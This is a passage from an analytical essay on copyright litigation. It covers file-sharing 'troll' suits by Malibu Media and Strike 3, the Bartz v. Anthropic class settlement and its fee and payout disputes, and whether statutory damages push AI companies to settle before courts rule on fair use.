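| 2014 | – | 2,204 | 4,272 | 52% |
| 2015 | – | 2,930 | 5,079 | 58% |
| 2016 | 6,483 | 1,362 | 3,681 | 37% |

The defendant counts are minimums because Sag took them from case titles. A suit against "John Does 1–76" adds 76 defendants, but a suit against "John Does" adds only one.

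From 2014 to 2016, John Doe suits made up 49.8% of all federal copyright suits, and almost all of them concerned file sharing. Malibu filed about 41% of all copyright suits in the first half of 2014. But the number of people targeted fell sharply because plaintiffs stopped suing thousands at once. The average John Doe suit had about 450 defendants in 2010 and fewer than five in 2016.

The suits' outcomes are much harder to count. Settlements are usually confidential, and a plaintiff can file the same notice of voluntary dismissal whether the defendant has paid or the plaintiff has given up, so the court docket often doesn't show which happened. Rulings for plaintiffs on the merits are rare. Sag and Haskell counted around 10,000 John Doe suits over six years and found that plaintiffs had won on the merits only when defendants admitted to acts that infringed.

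Strike 3 Holdings, which owns several pornography brands, is the most active plaintiff today and has filed more than 20,000 suits since 2017. TorrentFreak's *Strike 3's Piracy Litigation Campaign Broke More Records in 2025* (2025) reports that it filed 3,932 suits in 2024 and 4,088 in 2025, and that it has filed more than half of all US copyright suits in recent years. By comparison, all copyright owners together filed 1,019 file-sharing suits in 2017, according to TorrentFreak's *Strike 3 Filed a Record Number of Piracy Lawsuits This Year* (2022).

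There is no full count for 2026 yet, but the suits have continued. The Russell Firm's *Strike 3 Holdings Files Over 100 New Copyright Infringement Lawsuits* (2026) counted more than 100 between April 17 and April 24. That pace would produce about 4,500 in a year, though Strike 3 often files in batches. According to Van der Sar's *Adult Film Producer Unmasks Prolific 'John Doe' Torrent Pirate as Meta Executive*, in September the company was still filing thousands of John Doe suits a year and was also suing Meta over films allegedly used for AI training.

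Strike 3's cases end quickly. Of the 4,088 suits it filed in 2025, 2,775 (68%) had closed by the end of the year, typically after a confidential settlement. Courthouse News could not determine whether any of the 2024 suits had gone to trial. Local News Matters (2025) reported that all the suits Strike 3 filed in San Francisco in February 2024 ended within a year, after about five months on average.

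Defence lawyers in San Francisco told Local News Matters that most cases settled for $10,000 to $15,000. Civil Beat quotes a lawyer in Hawaii who put the usual price at $750 to $1,000 per film. These figures are compatible if plaintiffs accuse a typical defendant of sharing ten or more films.

Strike 3 doesn't publish its income from the suits. Some lawyers told Courthouse News that it makes $15 million to $20 million a year, and WDEF's *Porn Company Files Thousands Of Lawsuits Against Its Own Viewers*, which summarizes an analysis by *The Guardian*, gives an estimate of up to $30 million. At about 4,000 suits a year, the lawyers' range works out to $3,750 to $5,000 per suit. If each settlement were $10,000, 37.5% to 50% of defendants would have to settle to produce that income. These are guesses by outsiders, but they are consistent with the settlement prices that defence lawyers report.

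### Was the problem exaggerated?

Balganesh and Gelbach argue that Sag's account of suits against thousands of people does not fit his own data. Of the 3,544 John Doe suits over pornography in his spreadsheet, Malibu filed 2,144, or 60%. (They print 66%, which doesn't match these counts.) Malibu sued fewer than four people per suit on average, and by 2014 it was suing them one at a time. Other plaintiffs' John Doe suits over pornography fell from 693 in 2012 to 253 in 2013 and 15 in the first half of 2014.

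They also object to ranking plaintiffs by the number of people they sued. Sag's list puts a man named Ott first, with 15,551 defendants, and Malibu seventh, with 6,280. But Ott filed only one suit, and he dropped it before the judge decided whether to let him learn the defendants' names, so they may never have heard from him.

Balganesh and Gelbach are right that by 2014 the typical alleged trolling suit had one defendant or a few. They attribute the growth in filings to the low cost of reusing paperwork. Once a law firm has written one complaint, it can file nearly the same document against anyone else, so it doesn't need to put thousands of people in one case.

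Sag's own model of a plaintiff's profit supports them:

profit = N × (P × Y − V) − F

N is the number of defendants, P is the average settlement, Y is the share of defendants who pay, V is the cost per defendant and F is the fixed cost. In Sag's example, a plaintiff sues 5,000 people in one case, with fixed costs of $100,000 and another $1,000 per defendant. Each defendant who settles pays $3,000. The plaintiff makes $3.9 million if 60% pay, breaks even if 34% pay and loses $600,000 if 30% pay. (Sag prints the loss as $150,000, but his formula gives $600,000.)

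If judges make the plaintiff sue each person separately, the added $400 filing fee per defendant raises the break-even share to about 47%. If the plaintiff also raises its demand from $3,000 to $4,000, the share falls back to about 36%. Separate suits also take more of the lawyers' time, but the business can survive. Sag cites lawyers who say that Malibu raised its demands when it began suing people one at a time.

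Balganesh and Gelbach go further and say that Malibu is not a troll. They rely on the case before Judge Baylson, a trial meant to test whether Malibu's claims would hold up. Malibu made its own films, spent more than $2 million a year on them and had about 50,000 subscribers. It estimated that 80,000 people in the United States illegally downloaded its films in a typical month, and it was spending $35,000 a month on encryption and on faster downloads to compete with BitTorrent. The judge found that piracy had caused it real losses.

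Two of the three defendants in the trial admitted liability and settled. The third, Bryan White, lied under oath and wiped his computer to hide what he had done, then confessed. Baylson ordered him to pay $22,500 for each of five films, or $112,500 in total, plus $128,350.50 in legal fees and costs.

The trial shows that Malibu had a real business and that some of its targets had infringed its copyrights. It is much weaker evidence about the thousands of people whose cases never reached trial. A film company can lose sales to piracy and still run its lawsuits mainly for profit. Malibu is clearly not a troll under Balganesh's original definition, because it owned and sold its own films. Under Sag's definition, the answer depends on why Malibu sued, which one trial can't establish.

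Later filings undermine the claim that the problem was exaggerated. Strike 3, suing people one at a time, has filed more suits in a single year than all John Doe plaintiffs combined filed in 2015, the peak year in Sag and Haskell's data. Balganesh and Gelbach were right that mass joinder was unnecessary, but this also meant that courts could not end the suits by refusing it.

### Righthaven and Prenda Law

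Righthaven failed because it didn't own the copyrights it sued over. In 2010 and 2011 it looked for newspaper articles that bloggers had reposted, nominally acquired the copyright in each article from the newspaper and demanded money. At first this produced a string of quick settlements. Then several defendants showed that their copying was fair use, and Righthaven's lack of ownership, a more serious problem, came to light.

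Only the owner of an exclusive right under copyright, such as the right to reproduce a work, can sue for infringement. Righthaven's assignments appeared to transfer such a right, but a secret agreement with one newspaper publisher, Stephens Media, left the publisher with the exclusive right to exploit the articles and gave Righthaven only a right to sue and share the proceeds. Judges dismissed the suits, and Righthaven soon became insolvent.

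Prenda Law failed because of fraud. The firm's lawyers sued people over pornographic films and, according to media reports and court records that Sag cites, used its website to name those who wouldn't settle. In 2013 a federal judge in California sanctioned the lawyers for deceiving the court and bringing "vexatious litigation designed to coerce settlement". Prenda had also put its clients' films on BitTorrent itself so that it could sue people who downloaded them. In 2016 federal prosecutors charged two of its principals, John Steele and Paul Hansmeier, with a scheme to obtain millions of dollars in settlements by deceiving courts. Steele pleaded guilty the following year.

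Balganesh and Gelbach consider Prenda a minor part of copyright trolling. Two companies linked to it filed 191 John Doe suits in 2012, about 16% of that year's total in Sag's data, so its share was not negligible. But Balganesh and Gelbach are right that its crimes were not typical of other trolls. Neither collapse did much to hinder plaintiffs that own their films and don't lie to judges.

### What judges did

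Judges had more effect on how plaintiffs filed their suits than on whether they filed them. Federal rules let a plaintiff sue several people together if the claims arise from the same transaction or series of transactions. Some judges thought a BitTorrent swarm met this test, because everyone in it knowingly helps the others get the film. Others disagreed, because two members may have joined months apart and never exchanged anything. One expert estimated that the average participant contacts only 0.61% of the swarm.

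Judges also disagreed about whether it was practical to sue many people in one case. A single trial of 5,000 people with 5,000 different defenses would be impossible, but some judges reasoned that hardly any defendants would reach trial, so it was efficient to handle the early steps together. Others objected that plaintiffs were using the courts to collect settlements without paying the filing fees for separate cases. A New York judge calculated that the plaintiffs in one group of cases had avoided more than $25,000 in fees this way.

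Closer scrutiny of IP addresses raised the cost of each case. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that being the subscriber behind an IP address is not enough to make someone the infringer, as TorrentFreak's *Copyright Troll Files Over 1000 Piracy Lawsuits in Half a Year* (2019) explains. Nearly all the frequent plaintiffs other than Strike 3 have since given up, according to TorrentFreak's *'Copyright Troll' Has Already Filed Over 1,000 Piracy Lawsuits This Year* (2022). Strike 3 responded by collecting more evidence, such as defendants' social media posts, and has requested data from Google and Netflix. This may have reduced the number of innocent people it sues, but the company still filed more suits every year.

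A judge can also stop a suit early by refusing the subpoena. Judge Lamberth did this to Strike 3 in 2018, calling the company a copyright troll and accusing it of wanting the court to oversee a "high-tech shakedown". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reversed him in 2020. It held, among other things, that he should not have given weight to the films' pornographic content.

Fee awards and sanctions have been weaker limits. The Supreme Court held in *Fogerty v. Fantasy* (1994) that courts must treat winning defendants and winning plaintiffs alike when awarding legal fees. But courts can decline to award fees, and the defendant has to pay for the defence first. If the plaintiff withdraws early, the defendant also has few fees to recover.

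Courts have imposed only small sanctions on plaintiffs whose conduct fell short of fraud. Malibu attached to some of its complaints a list of films with embarrassing titles, which it did not own but said the defendants had downloaded. A judge in Wisconsin fined it $2,200 for this, about the amount of one settlement.

Balganesh and Gelbach suggest that judges could enforce the deadline for serving defendants. Plaintiffs that only wanted to send letters would lose their cases, and defendants would learn that the threat to litigate was often empty. Enforcing the deadline would do little to stop a plaintiff willing to serve every defendant, though it would make each case more expensive for that plaintiff.

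### How much depends on statutory damages?

The campaigns had different features, which gives some idea of what trolling requires.

| | Statutory damages | Mass joinder | Unnamed defendants | Embarrassing works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righthaven, 2010–2011 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Large BitTorrent suits, 2010–2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Mainstream film companies, 2015–2016 | Yes | Small groups | Yes | No |
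| Malibu from 2014, and Strike 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Joining many defendants cheaply in one suit made the early BitTorrent campaigns more profitable, but Malibu and Strike 3 have managed without it. Plaintiffs need the John Doe procedure to sue people they know only by IP address. Righthaven did not need it because it could usually see who had reposted an article.

Embarrassment raises the amount people will pay to settle, because it adds the value of keeping their names out of the case to the right-hand side of the settlement condition. Steve Vondran, a San Francisco lawyer who has handled close to 500 Strike 3 cases, told Local News Matters that people with good jobs at prominent companies settle to avoid the shame, sometimes even when they think they did nothing. About three quarters of John Doe suits in 2013 concerned pornography. The mainstream film companies were able to sue without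 relying on embarrassment, but they have mostly stopped, while Strike 3 has expanded. Shame may matter more now that plaintiffs have to pay a filing fee and gather evidence for each person.

Balganesh and Gelbach suspect that the cost of defence matters most. The settlement condition partly supports them, since $5,000 in legal costs is enough to make a defendant pay $4,000 to settle. But any federal lawsuit is expensive to defend, and that alone doesn't make it worthwhile to sue a stranger over a $20 film. Statutory damages make the claim large enough to justify the filing fee and prevent the defendant from ending the case cheaply by admitting infringement.

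All four campaigns took place under the same US statute, so comparing them can't show that trolling would disappear without statutory damages. It might continue with smaller settlements. Sag mentions Rightscorp, which offered accused file sharers settlements for as little as $20 per infringement and said in 2014 that it had closed more than 75,000 cases. He expects such companies could continue if Congress lowered the range of statutory damages. But at $20 each, 75,000 settlements would bring in $1.5 million, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what Strike 3 makes in a year.

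## What happened when the formula met a real corpus in Bartz v. Anthropic?

Most file-sharing suits end in confidential settlements, so outsiders can only guess at the sums. *Bartz v. Anthropic* also settled before trial, but it was a class action, and a judge has to review a class action settlement in open court. This made the settlement amount, the lawyers' fees and the objections public.

### The complaint and the fair use ruling

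The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. They alleged that Anthropic had collected copyrighted books from the internet without paying for any of them, and had made further copies for training without a licence.

A jury might well have found Anthropic's infringement willful, given the evidence of piracy. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in his *Order on Fair Use* that co-founder Benjamin Mann knew the LibGen books were pirated when he downloaded them. When PiLiMi, a copy of the shadow library Z-Library, became available in 2022, a co-founder messaged his colleagues "just in time!" and one replied "zlibrary my beloved". Anthropic started buying and scanning books in 2024, after its chief executive and its head of training discussed what all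 the books in LibGen would cost.

On June 23, 2025, Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and concluded that it did not displace demand for the books, according to Chauvet and Mottahed's *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) called the ruling a win for the AI industry. The win was much smaller for Anthropic, which still faced the full range of statutory damages for the piracy.

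### How three authors came to represent half a million books

To bring a class action for damages in federal court, plaintiffs must show that the questions their claims share outweigh those that differ between members. In a note for a New York University law journal, written before any AI class had won certification, Chang argues that a class seeking actual damages would almost always fail this test. Each owner would have to show that the developer used their work, how the work affected the model and what they lost.

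Chang relies on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Amchem v. Windsor*, the Court refused to let people whose asbestos exposure differed in kind and duration form a single class. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, it rejected calculating damages for a sample of class members and extending the result to the rest.

With statutory damages, the owner can skip the hardest step, proving a loss. But Chang considers them a poor solution for most creators because they depend on early registration. The standard fee is $65 for one work, so a prolific poet or songwriter might have to spend thousands of dollars to guard against copying that may never happen.

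Alsup certified a class on July 17, 2025, and his order fits both parts of Chang's argument. He limited the class to books with timely registrations, so every member could claim statutory damages and no group within the class would want a different remedy from the rest. Anyone who thought their loss was exceptional could opt out and sue alone. Authors who had not registered in time kept only their claims for actual damages, which Chang thinks are nearly impossible to prove.

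The case also avoided a problem that Chang expected, identifying whose work a developer had used. The claim concerned downloading, so nobody had to trace a book's effect on a model, and Anthropic had saved catalogues of what it took. Anthropic argued that errors in the catalogues would require a separate inquiry for each book. Its expert reviewed 13,733 complaints from LibGen's users but could not name one partial book among Anthropic's LibGen files. He did find ten files, out of five million, that contained no book. Alsup thought a trial could handle errors like these.

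Nguyen and Porter had already argued, in the same journal as Chang, that training claims suit class actions. They reasoned that an AI company treats all the owners in essentially the same way, and that owners need to act as a group to have enough leverage to bargain with a company worth billions. They expected claims over outputs to be harder to certify, because each would need its own proof and raise its own defences. For example, showing that a model recites one novel does little to prove that it recites another.

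Anthropic's lawyers answered that authors did not need a class because statutory damages are "designed to give litigation value to each individual case", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement*. This may justify smaller awards when owners share the cost of one lawsuit, but few authors could have afforded to sue alone.

The class included publishers as well as authors. An author who sells publishing rights for royalties still has a stake in them, so the author can sue as well as the publisher. Alsup allowed only one recovery per book and left the two to divide it. He predicted that they would disagree only "in the rarest of instances", because they are in business together.

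### Why Anthropic settled

Class certification changed Anthropic's potential liability far more than the fair use ruling did. Anthropic had pirated six books by the three original plaintiffs, for which it would have owed at most $900,000 plus legal fees. A class of 482,460 works raised the maximum to $72.4 billion, about 80,000 times as much.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification before the trial, which was due to begin on December 1, 2025, according to the law firm Benesch. In its brief, quoted by Law360, Anthropic complained that Alsup had rushed to certify a class "threatening hundreds of billions of dollars in statutory damages" without a reliable way to identify its members. In the legal newspaper The Recorder, one commentator warned of "business-ending liability" and a litigator predicted that the possible damages might soon lead Anthropic to settle.

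Anthropic agreed to settle in late August, about six weeks after certification, while its request was still before the Ninth Circuit. That timing is strong evidence that the size of the class drove the settlement, though the approaching trial must have added to the pressure.

Alsup delayed preliminary approval of the agreement in early September because he had questions about how authors and publishers would divide the money, according to Publishers Weekly's *Opening Shots* (2025). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

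### The terms

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the main terms in its final order:

- Anthropic pays $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each before fees and costs. It gets nothing back if some owners fail to claim.
- It destroys the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them.
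- Owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past downloading and copying of the listed books. They keep all claims over outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after August 25, 2025.

Anthropic therefore paid only for past conduct. Nguyen and Porter had expected a settlement to cover outputs as well, and hoped that class actions would lead to licences for AI training, but this settlement contains no licence. The narrow release probably made approval easier, since a court in 2011 rejected a settlement over Google's book scanning partly because it released future claims. That settlement also offered at most about a tenth as much per book.

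Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models. News coverage such as the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) nevertheless described the books as used to train Claude. Anthropic's statement doesn't cover Books3, the earlier pirated collection, or models it never released. Alsup wrote in his certification order that Anthropic's models suffered a "performance hit" after the company stopped training on pirated books, so it had evidently trained some models on them.

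The settlement administrator sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential class members. By April 16, 2026, owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. Martínez-Olguín cited a case in which a judge had described an 86% rate as far above average. There were only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works (0.37%). These figures show that nearly all owners preferred the settlement to suing alone. But suing alone was so expensive that owners may have accepted a price they thought was unfair.

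The judge also received 54 objections and comments. Some objectors wanted Anthropic to delete its models, credit its sources or stop training on scanned books, and several Italian publishers wanted the class to be broader. She rejected all the objections. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* points out that the most substantial ones came from people outside the class. These people had no standing to object, but they also gave up no claims.

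### What the price was based on

The settlement works out at $3,109 per listed book, just over four times the $750 minimum. The total equals the average cost of a 2% chance of paying the $72.4 billion maximum and a 98% chance of paying nothing. A jury could also have awarded many sums between the minimum and the maximum, and the table shows the same calculation for some of them.

| Award per book | Total for 482,460 books | Chance of this verdict that would be worth $1.5 billion |
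|---|---|---|
| $750 | $361.8 million | None, since even a certain loss costs less |
| $9,250 | $4.5 billion | 34% |
| $30,000 | $14.5 billion | 10% |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | 2% |

A quarter of the jury awards for willful infringement that Brady and colleagues studied were below $9,250 per work. A one-in-three chance of an award of that size seems plausible given the evidence against Anthropic. The company could therefore have had good reason to pay $1.5 billion even if it thought the jury would never award the maximum. It would have had no such reason if the jury had been limited to $750 per work.

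The plaintiffs did not have to prove a loss to reach this price. Actual damages would probably have been a tiny fraction of the settlement, even if they had depended partly on what Anthropic later paid for printed copies, as Benesch suggests.

The price looks more reasonable next to the $5,000 that Microsoft offered for a licence to train on a HarperCollins book, but the similarity may be largely a coincidence. Alsup had ruled that Anthropic did not need a licence for training, and the settlement did not grant one.

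NPR reports that some authors consider the payment small compensation for the threat they see from AI companies. Martínez-Olguín told objectors who thought the amount too low that the class could lose at trial and receive nothing, and that even if it won, appeals could take years and Anthropic's finances could change.

Her warning that a court might find a multi-billion-dollar verdict unconstitutional seems the weakest of her reasons for accepting the settlement. If a jury had awarded $30,000 per book and a court had then cut the total by 80%, the class would still have received $2.9 billion, almost twice the settlement. The possibility of losing outright and the delay were both better reasons.

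The worry about Anthropic's finances turned out to be unnecessary. *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (Entangled Text, 2026) reports that the company went public in November, and the settlement is less than 2% of the $81.3 billion in that headline. But the authors had to decide by February whether to opt out, when they could not have known this.

### A windfall for the lawyers

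The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million, or 20% of the fund, and later reduced their request to $187.5 million. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually treat 25% as a reasonable share, but they may depart from it when the fund is so large that a percentage would give the lawyers a windfall.

Martínez-Olguín based the fee on the lawyers' work instead. They had reported or projected 34,381.6 hours, worth about $27.1 million at their normal rates. She multiplied this by 3.75 to reflect their risk and the result they obtained, which gave $101,561,111, or about 6.8% of the fund. The $187.5 million would have been 6.92 times the value of their hours at normal rates, whereas the two large settlements she used for comparison had multiples of 1.99 and 2.5. Authors Alliance calculates that the lawyers still receive about $2,953 an hour.

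The reduction from $187.5 million comes to about $195 per claimed book. Paying by the hour can discourage lawyers from settling quickly or taking uncertain cases, and the multiplier is supposed to correct for that. The judge added that a percentage fee would be a windfall even if the lawyers had made the class larger by uncovering the full extent of the piracy.

She compared the lawyers' pay with their work, but the statute doesn't require anyone to compare an owner's award with the owner's loss. An author who would have earned a small royalty on one sale can receive a share of $3,000.

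In August, law firms that had represented authors' and publishers' interests filed two notices of appeal. They challenged only the fee award, according to Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026). Martínez-Olguín had awarded no fees to lawyers the court had not appointed to represent the class. Because the appeals did not challenge the settlement, the administrator could proceed with the payments.

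### Authors against publishers

Alsup was too optimistic about how authors and publishers would divide the money. The plan defaulted to an equal split for trade and academic books, and some authors resented even that. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes one author who lost the payment on three books because her publisher never registered them. The same publisher is now entitled to half the money for two books it did register.

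Textbooks and other educational works, roughly a quarter of the class, had no default split. The shares depend on the publishing contracts, and many publishers have claimed 85% to 95%, according to Albanese's *In Letter to the Court, Textbook Authors Complain of Unfair Process* (2026). He reports that Kim Pawlak, who runs the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, wrote to the court that some publishers claim most of the money even for out-of-print books whose rights may have returned to the author.

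The publishers may be right about some of these contracts. But Pawlak objects that the contracts often run to more than 20 pages and don't cover AI training or class settlements, so authors can't tell what share to ask for. If a publisher claims 90% of $3,100, the author receives $310. Hiring a lawyer to win an equal split would gain the author another $1,240 at most, and the legal fees could easily exceed that. A large publisher can spread the cost of one lawyer over thousands of books.

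The class action had solved this problem between authors and Anthropic by letting the authors share the cost of the lawsuit. The problem returned when authors had to argue with their publishers one book at a time. If they can't agree, a court-appointed special master decides, and neither side can appeal. The Authors Guild and other writers' groups have asked publishers to give up their claims on out-of-print books and to use part of their payments to help authors who missed out because nobody had registered their work.

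### The first payments

By September 2026, Anthropic had paid $1.05 billion into an escrow account, and the money had earned nearly $25 million in interest, according to Hershberger's *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (2026). The lawyers planned to send the first payments in the first half of November, but in October they postponed them to the week of November 23, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2026). Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026) reports that authors began receiving money that week.

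The first payment is about $2,203.56 per book, after legal fees and expenses but before the author and publisher divide it. The Authors Guild's *Important Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts this at about 70% of the total, which would make the full amount about $3,150. That is slightly more than the original $3,109, even after legal fees, because the money for unclaimed books goes to the owners who did claim.

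Anthropic was originally going to pay in instalments until September 2027, as Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026) explains. But going public made the remaining $450 million due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text. Owners who still disagree about their shares will have to wait longer, because the administrator will hold the money for a disputed book until they resolve the dispute, according to the settlement's official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

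Payments began 27 months after three writers filed the complaint, which is fast for a case of this size. The per-work formula, combined with a class action, therefore worked very well to compensate the owners of registered books, even though the threat of statutory damages that led to the payments had little to do with any loss they had proved.

The largest payments will go to companies that own rights in many books. Bloomsbury, a London publisher, announced on December 7 that it had received a first payment of £7.2 million ($9.3 million), according to EconoTimes' *Bloomsbury Reports £7.2 Million First Receipt From Anthropic Settlement* (2026). If Bloomsbury received half of the first payment for each book, the £7.2 million would cover about 8,400 books.

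## Do large per-work claims keep courts from ruling on the merits?

Anthropic settled before the Ninth Circuit could review the class certification, the issue of the pirated books, or the ruling that training was fair use. AI companies' lobbyists argue that this is a general problem, because a defendant that could be ruined by losing may settle even a case it would probably win. If enough defendants settle, they argue, courts won't rule on the merits, meaning whether the conduct was lawful, and appeals courts will never resolve the legal questions.

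### The industry's complaint

Chamber of Progress, a campaign group whose partners include Amazon, Google, Midjourney and the music generator Suno, argued in October 2025 that statutory damages and class actions create a "coercive dynamic" that pushes AI companies into settling too early, according to Complete Music Update's *After Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement, big tech takes aim at statutory damages* (2025). The group was responding to the Trump administration's request for views on AI regulation. It said early settlements deny the public "judicial clarification" of fair use, so the next company to be sued is just as uncertain as the last. It wanted the Justice Department to warn courts about this in the pending AI cases, and then to propose reforms to Congress.

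The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also sent a submission, which Complete Music Update describes only as repeating the case for fair use. Both groups quoted President Trump's remark that licensing every work an AI learns from "isn't doable".

Copyright owners answer that a company can avoid the risk by buying licences first. That is good advice if the company needs a licence, but Chamber of Progress says the settlements leave open whether AI companies need one for training.

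### Why the size of the claim is not enough

A larger claim doesn't by itself make a settlement more likely. Two sides can settle if the most the defendant would pay exceeds the least the plaintiffs would accept. Suppose each side expects to spend $20 million on lawyers, and the plaintiffs think they have a 50% chance of winning, while the defendant puts the plaintiffs' chance at 30%.

| At stake | Least the plaintiffs would accept | Most the defendant would pay | Room to settle? |
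|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 million | $35 million | Yes |
| $1 billion | $480 million | $320 million | No |
| $1 billion, and losing would also destroy a business worth another $2 billion | $480 million | $920 million | Yes |

The two sides settle at $50 million, where the legal costs matter more than their disagreement about the odds, but go to trial at $1 billion, where the disagreement matters more. The displacement argument describes only the last row, where the defendant would pay up to $920 million to end a case it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. The argument therefore applies to companies that a loss would ruin, not to every company facing a large claim.

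This also means settled cases are not a random sample of disputes. If the facts are so clear that both sides predict the same result, they have little reason to pay for a trial. Cases tend to reach judgment when both sides expect to win or when the defendant can afford to lose. So even if AI companies won most of the decided cases, the companies that settled might not have won. A count of settlements also doesn't show how many of those defendants had a good defence.

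### How 139 lawsuits have turned out

The fullest count comes from the law professor Edward Lee's blog. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of the US cases, shows 139 suits as of August 31, 2026. Its labels, together with a July list of fair use decisions by Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, give these outcomes:

| Outcome | Suits | Which |
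|---|---|---|
| Settled completely | 2 | *Bartz*, and *Vacker v. ElevenLabs*, about cloned voices |
| Settled with some of the plaintiffs | 2 | Record labels against Suno and against Udio |
| Dropped by the plaintiff | 6 | Two against Nvidia, two against Suno, one each against Google and Meta |
| Dismissed by a judge | 2 | *Anders v. Stability AI*, and *Raw Story v. OpenAI*, which is on appeal |
| Ruling on whether training was fair use | 3 | *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, *Bartz*, *Kadrey v. Meta* |

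*Bartz* appears twice, so about 125 suits had reached none of these outcomes. The total of 139 is generous because it includes suits against pirate libraries and a few by shareholders of AI companies. It is also out of date, because copyright owners have kept suing. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new AI copyright suits that month.

Only two of 139 suits against AI companies had settled completely. By contrast, about two thirds of the file-sharing suits Strike 3 filed in 2025 had closed by the end of that year, typically after a settlement. If large claims usually forced AI companies to settle quickly, more of the suits against them should have settled by now.

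But most of these suits are recent. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Master list of lawsuits v. AI* (2024), which Lee kept updating, listed only 47 suits on August 12, 2025, about two weeks before Anthropic agreed to settle. So plaintiffs filed roughly 92 of the 139 within the following 13 months. The fair use ruling in *Bartz* came ten months after the complaint, but the one in *Kadrey* took almost two years and the one in *Ross* nearly five. Courts have not had time to rule in most of the newer suits, which may still settle. The count also leaves out companies that were never sued but bought licences because they feared a suit.

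Other countries offer a rough comparison, since most of them have no statutory damages for copyright. In February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* counted 81 suits in the United States, 26 elsewhere and seven decisions on AI training worldwide. If three of the seven decisions were American, courts had ruled in about 4% of US suits and 15% of foreign ones. We would expect a lower US rate if large claims kept courts from ruling on the merits, but this is weak evidence. Four foreign decisions are very few, and courts in other countries work at different speeds. Canada, which had 12 of the 26 foreign suits, also has statutory damages.

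### Kadrey v. Meta

Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and 11 other authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which Meta had taken from shadow libraries. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in June 2025, two days after Judge Alsup's ruling in *Bartz*. He agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative, but disagreed about the harm to authors. Chhabria thought a model could reduce sales of the original books by flooding the market with competing ones, even if the model never copied a sentence from the originals. He expected this "market dilution" to make training on copyrighted books unlawful in many cases.

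The authors lost because they hardly argued this point and offered no useful evidence for it. They relied mainly on two other harms. They said Llama could reproduce their books, but tests never made it produce more than about 50 words from any of them. They also said they had lost licence fees for training, which Chhabria rejected as circular, since Meta owes a fee only if the law requires a licence. Contreras sums up the decision as holding that training is usually not fair use but that Meta won because of "poor lawyering".

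The Meta ruling decided fair use, but only for 13 authors, because the judge had not certified a class. Even if they had sued over 200 books, the maximum statutory damages would have been $30 million, which Meta could easily pay. Alsup's fair use ruling in the Anthropic case also came before class certification, when the case concerned only six books. Both companies therefore got a ruling while little money was at stake, and Anthropic settled soon after certification increased its potential damages.

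This sequence is the best evidence for the industry's complaint, but it also suggests that the harm can be limited. If a judge decides fair use before certifying a class, the company doesn't yet face ruin and has less reason to settle. But the ruling is less useful to the company, because authors who weren't part of the case can still sue and make better arguments. Several of the newer suits against Meta are before Chhabria.

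### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court ruling on AI training came in a case about legal research. Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters database, contains court opinions and headnotes, which are short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from the opinions. According to Thomson Reuters, as summarized in Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Ross asked for a licence, was turned down, and then got the material through another company, LegalEase. Ross trained its system on memos based on the headnotes.

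In 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, left much of the case for a jury. He changed his mind in 2025 and ruled that Ross had infringed and that its use was not fair. The Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, agreed on September 29, 2026. It held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross could not claim fair use for training a product meant to compete with Westlaw (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). The court described the dispute as an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

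Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. He may be right that the ruling should worry companies whose products compete directly with their sources, as news publishers say ChatGPT does. But Ross did not generate text, and it copied from its closest competitor to sell lawyers much the same service. That is an easier case for the copyright owner than a chatbot trained on millions of novels. Courts in California and New York, where most of the large suits are, also don't have to follow the Third Circuit.

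*Ross* only partly fits the displacement argument. The suit ruined the company, which closed its research platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of litigation. But an award of statutory damages didn't cause the closure, and Ross kept fighting the suit for five more years. A company that has already lost its business has little reason to pay to settle.

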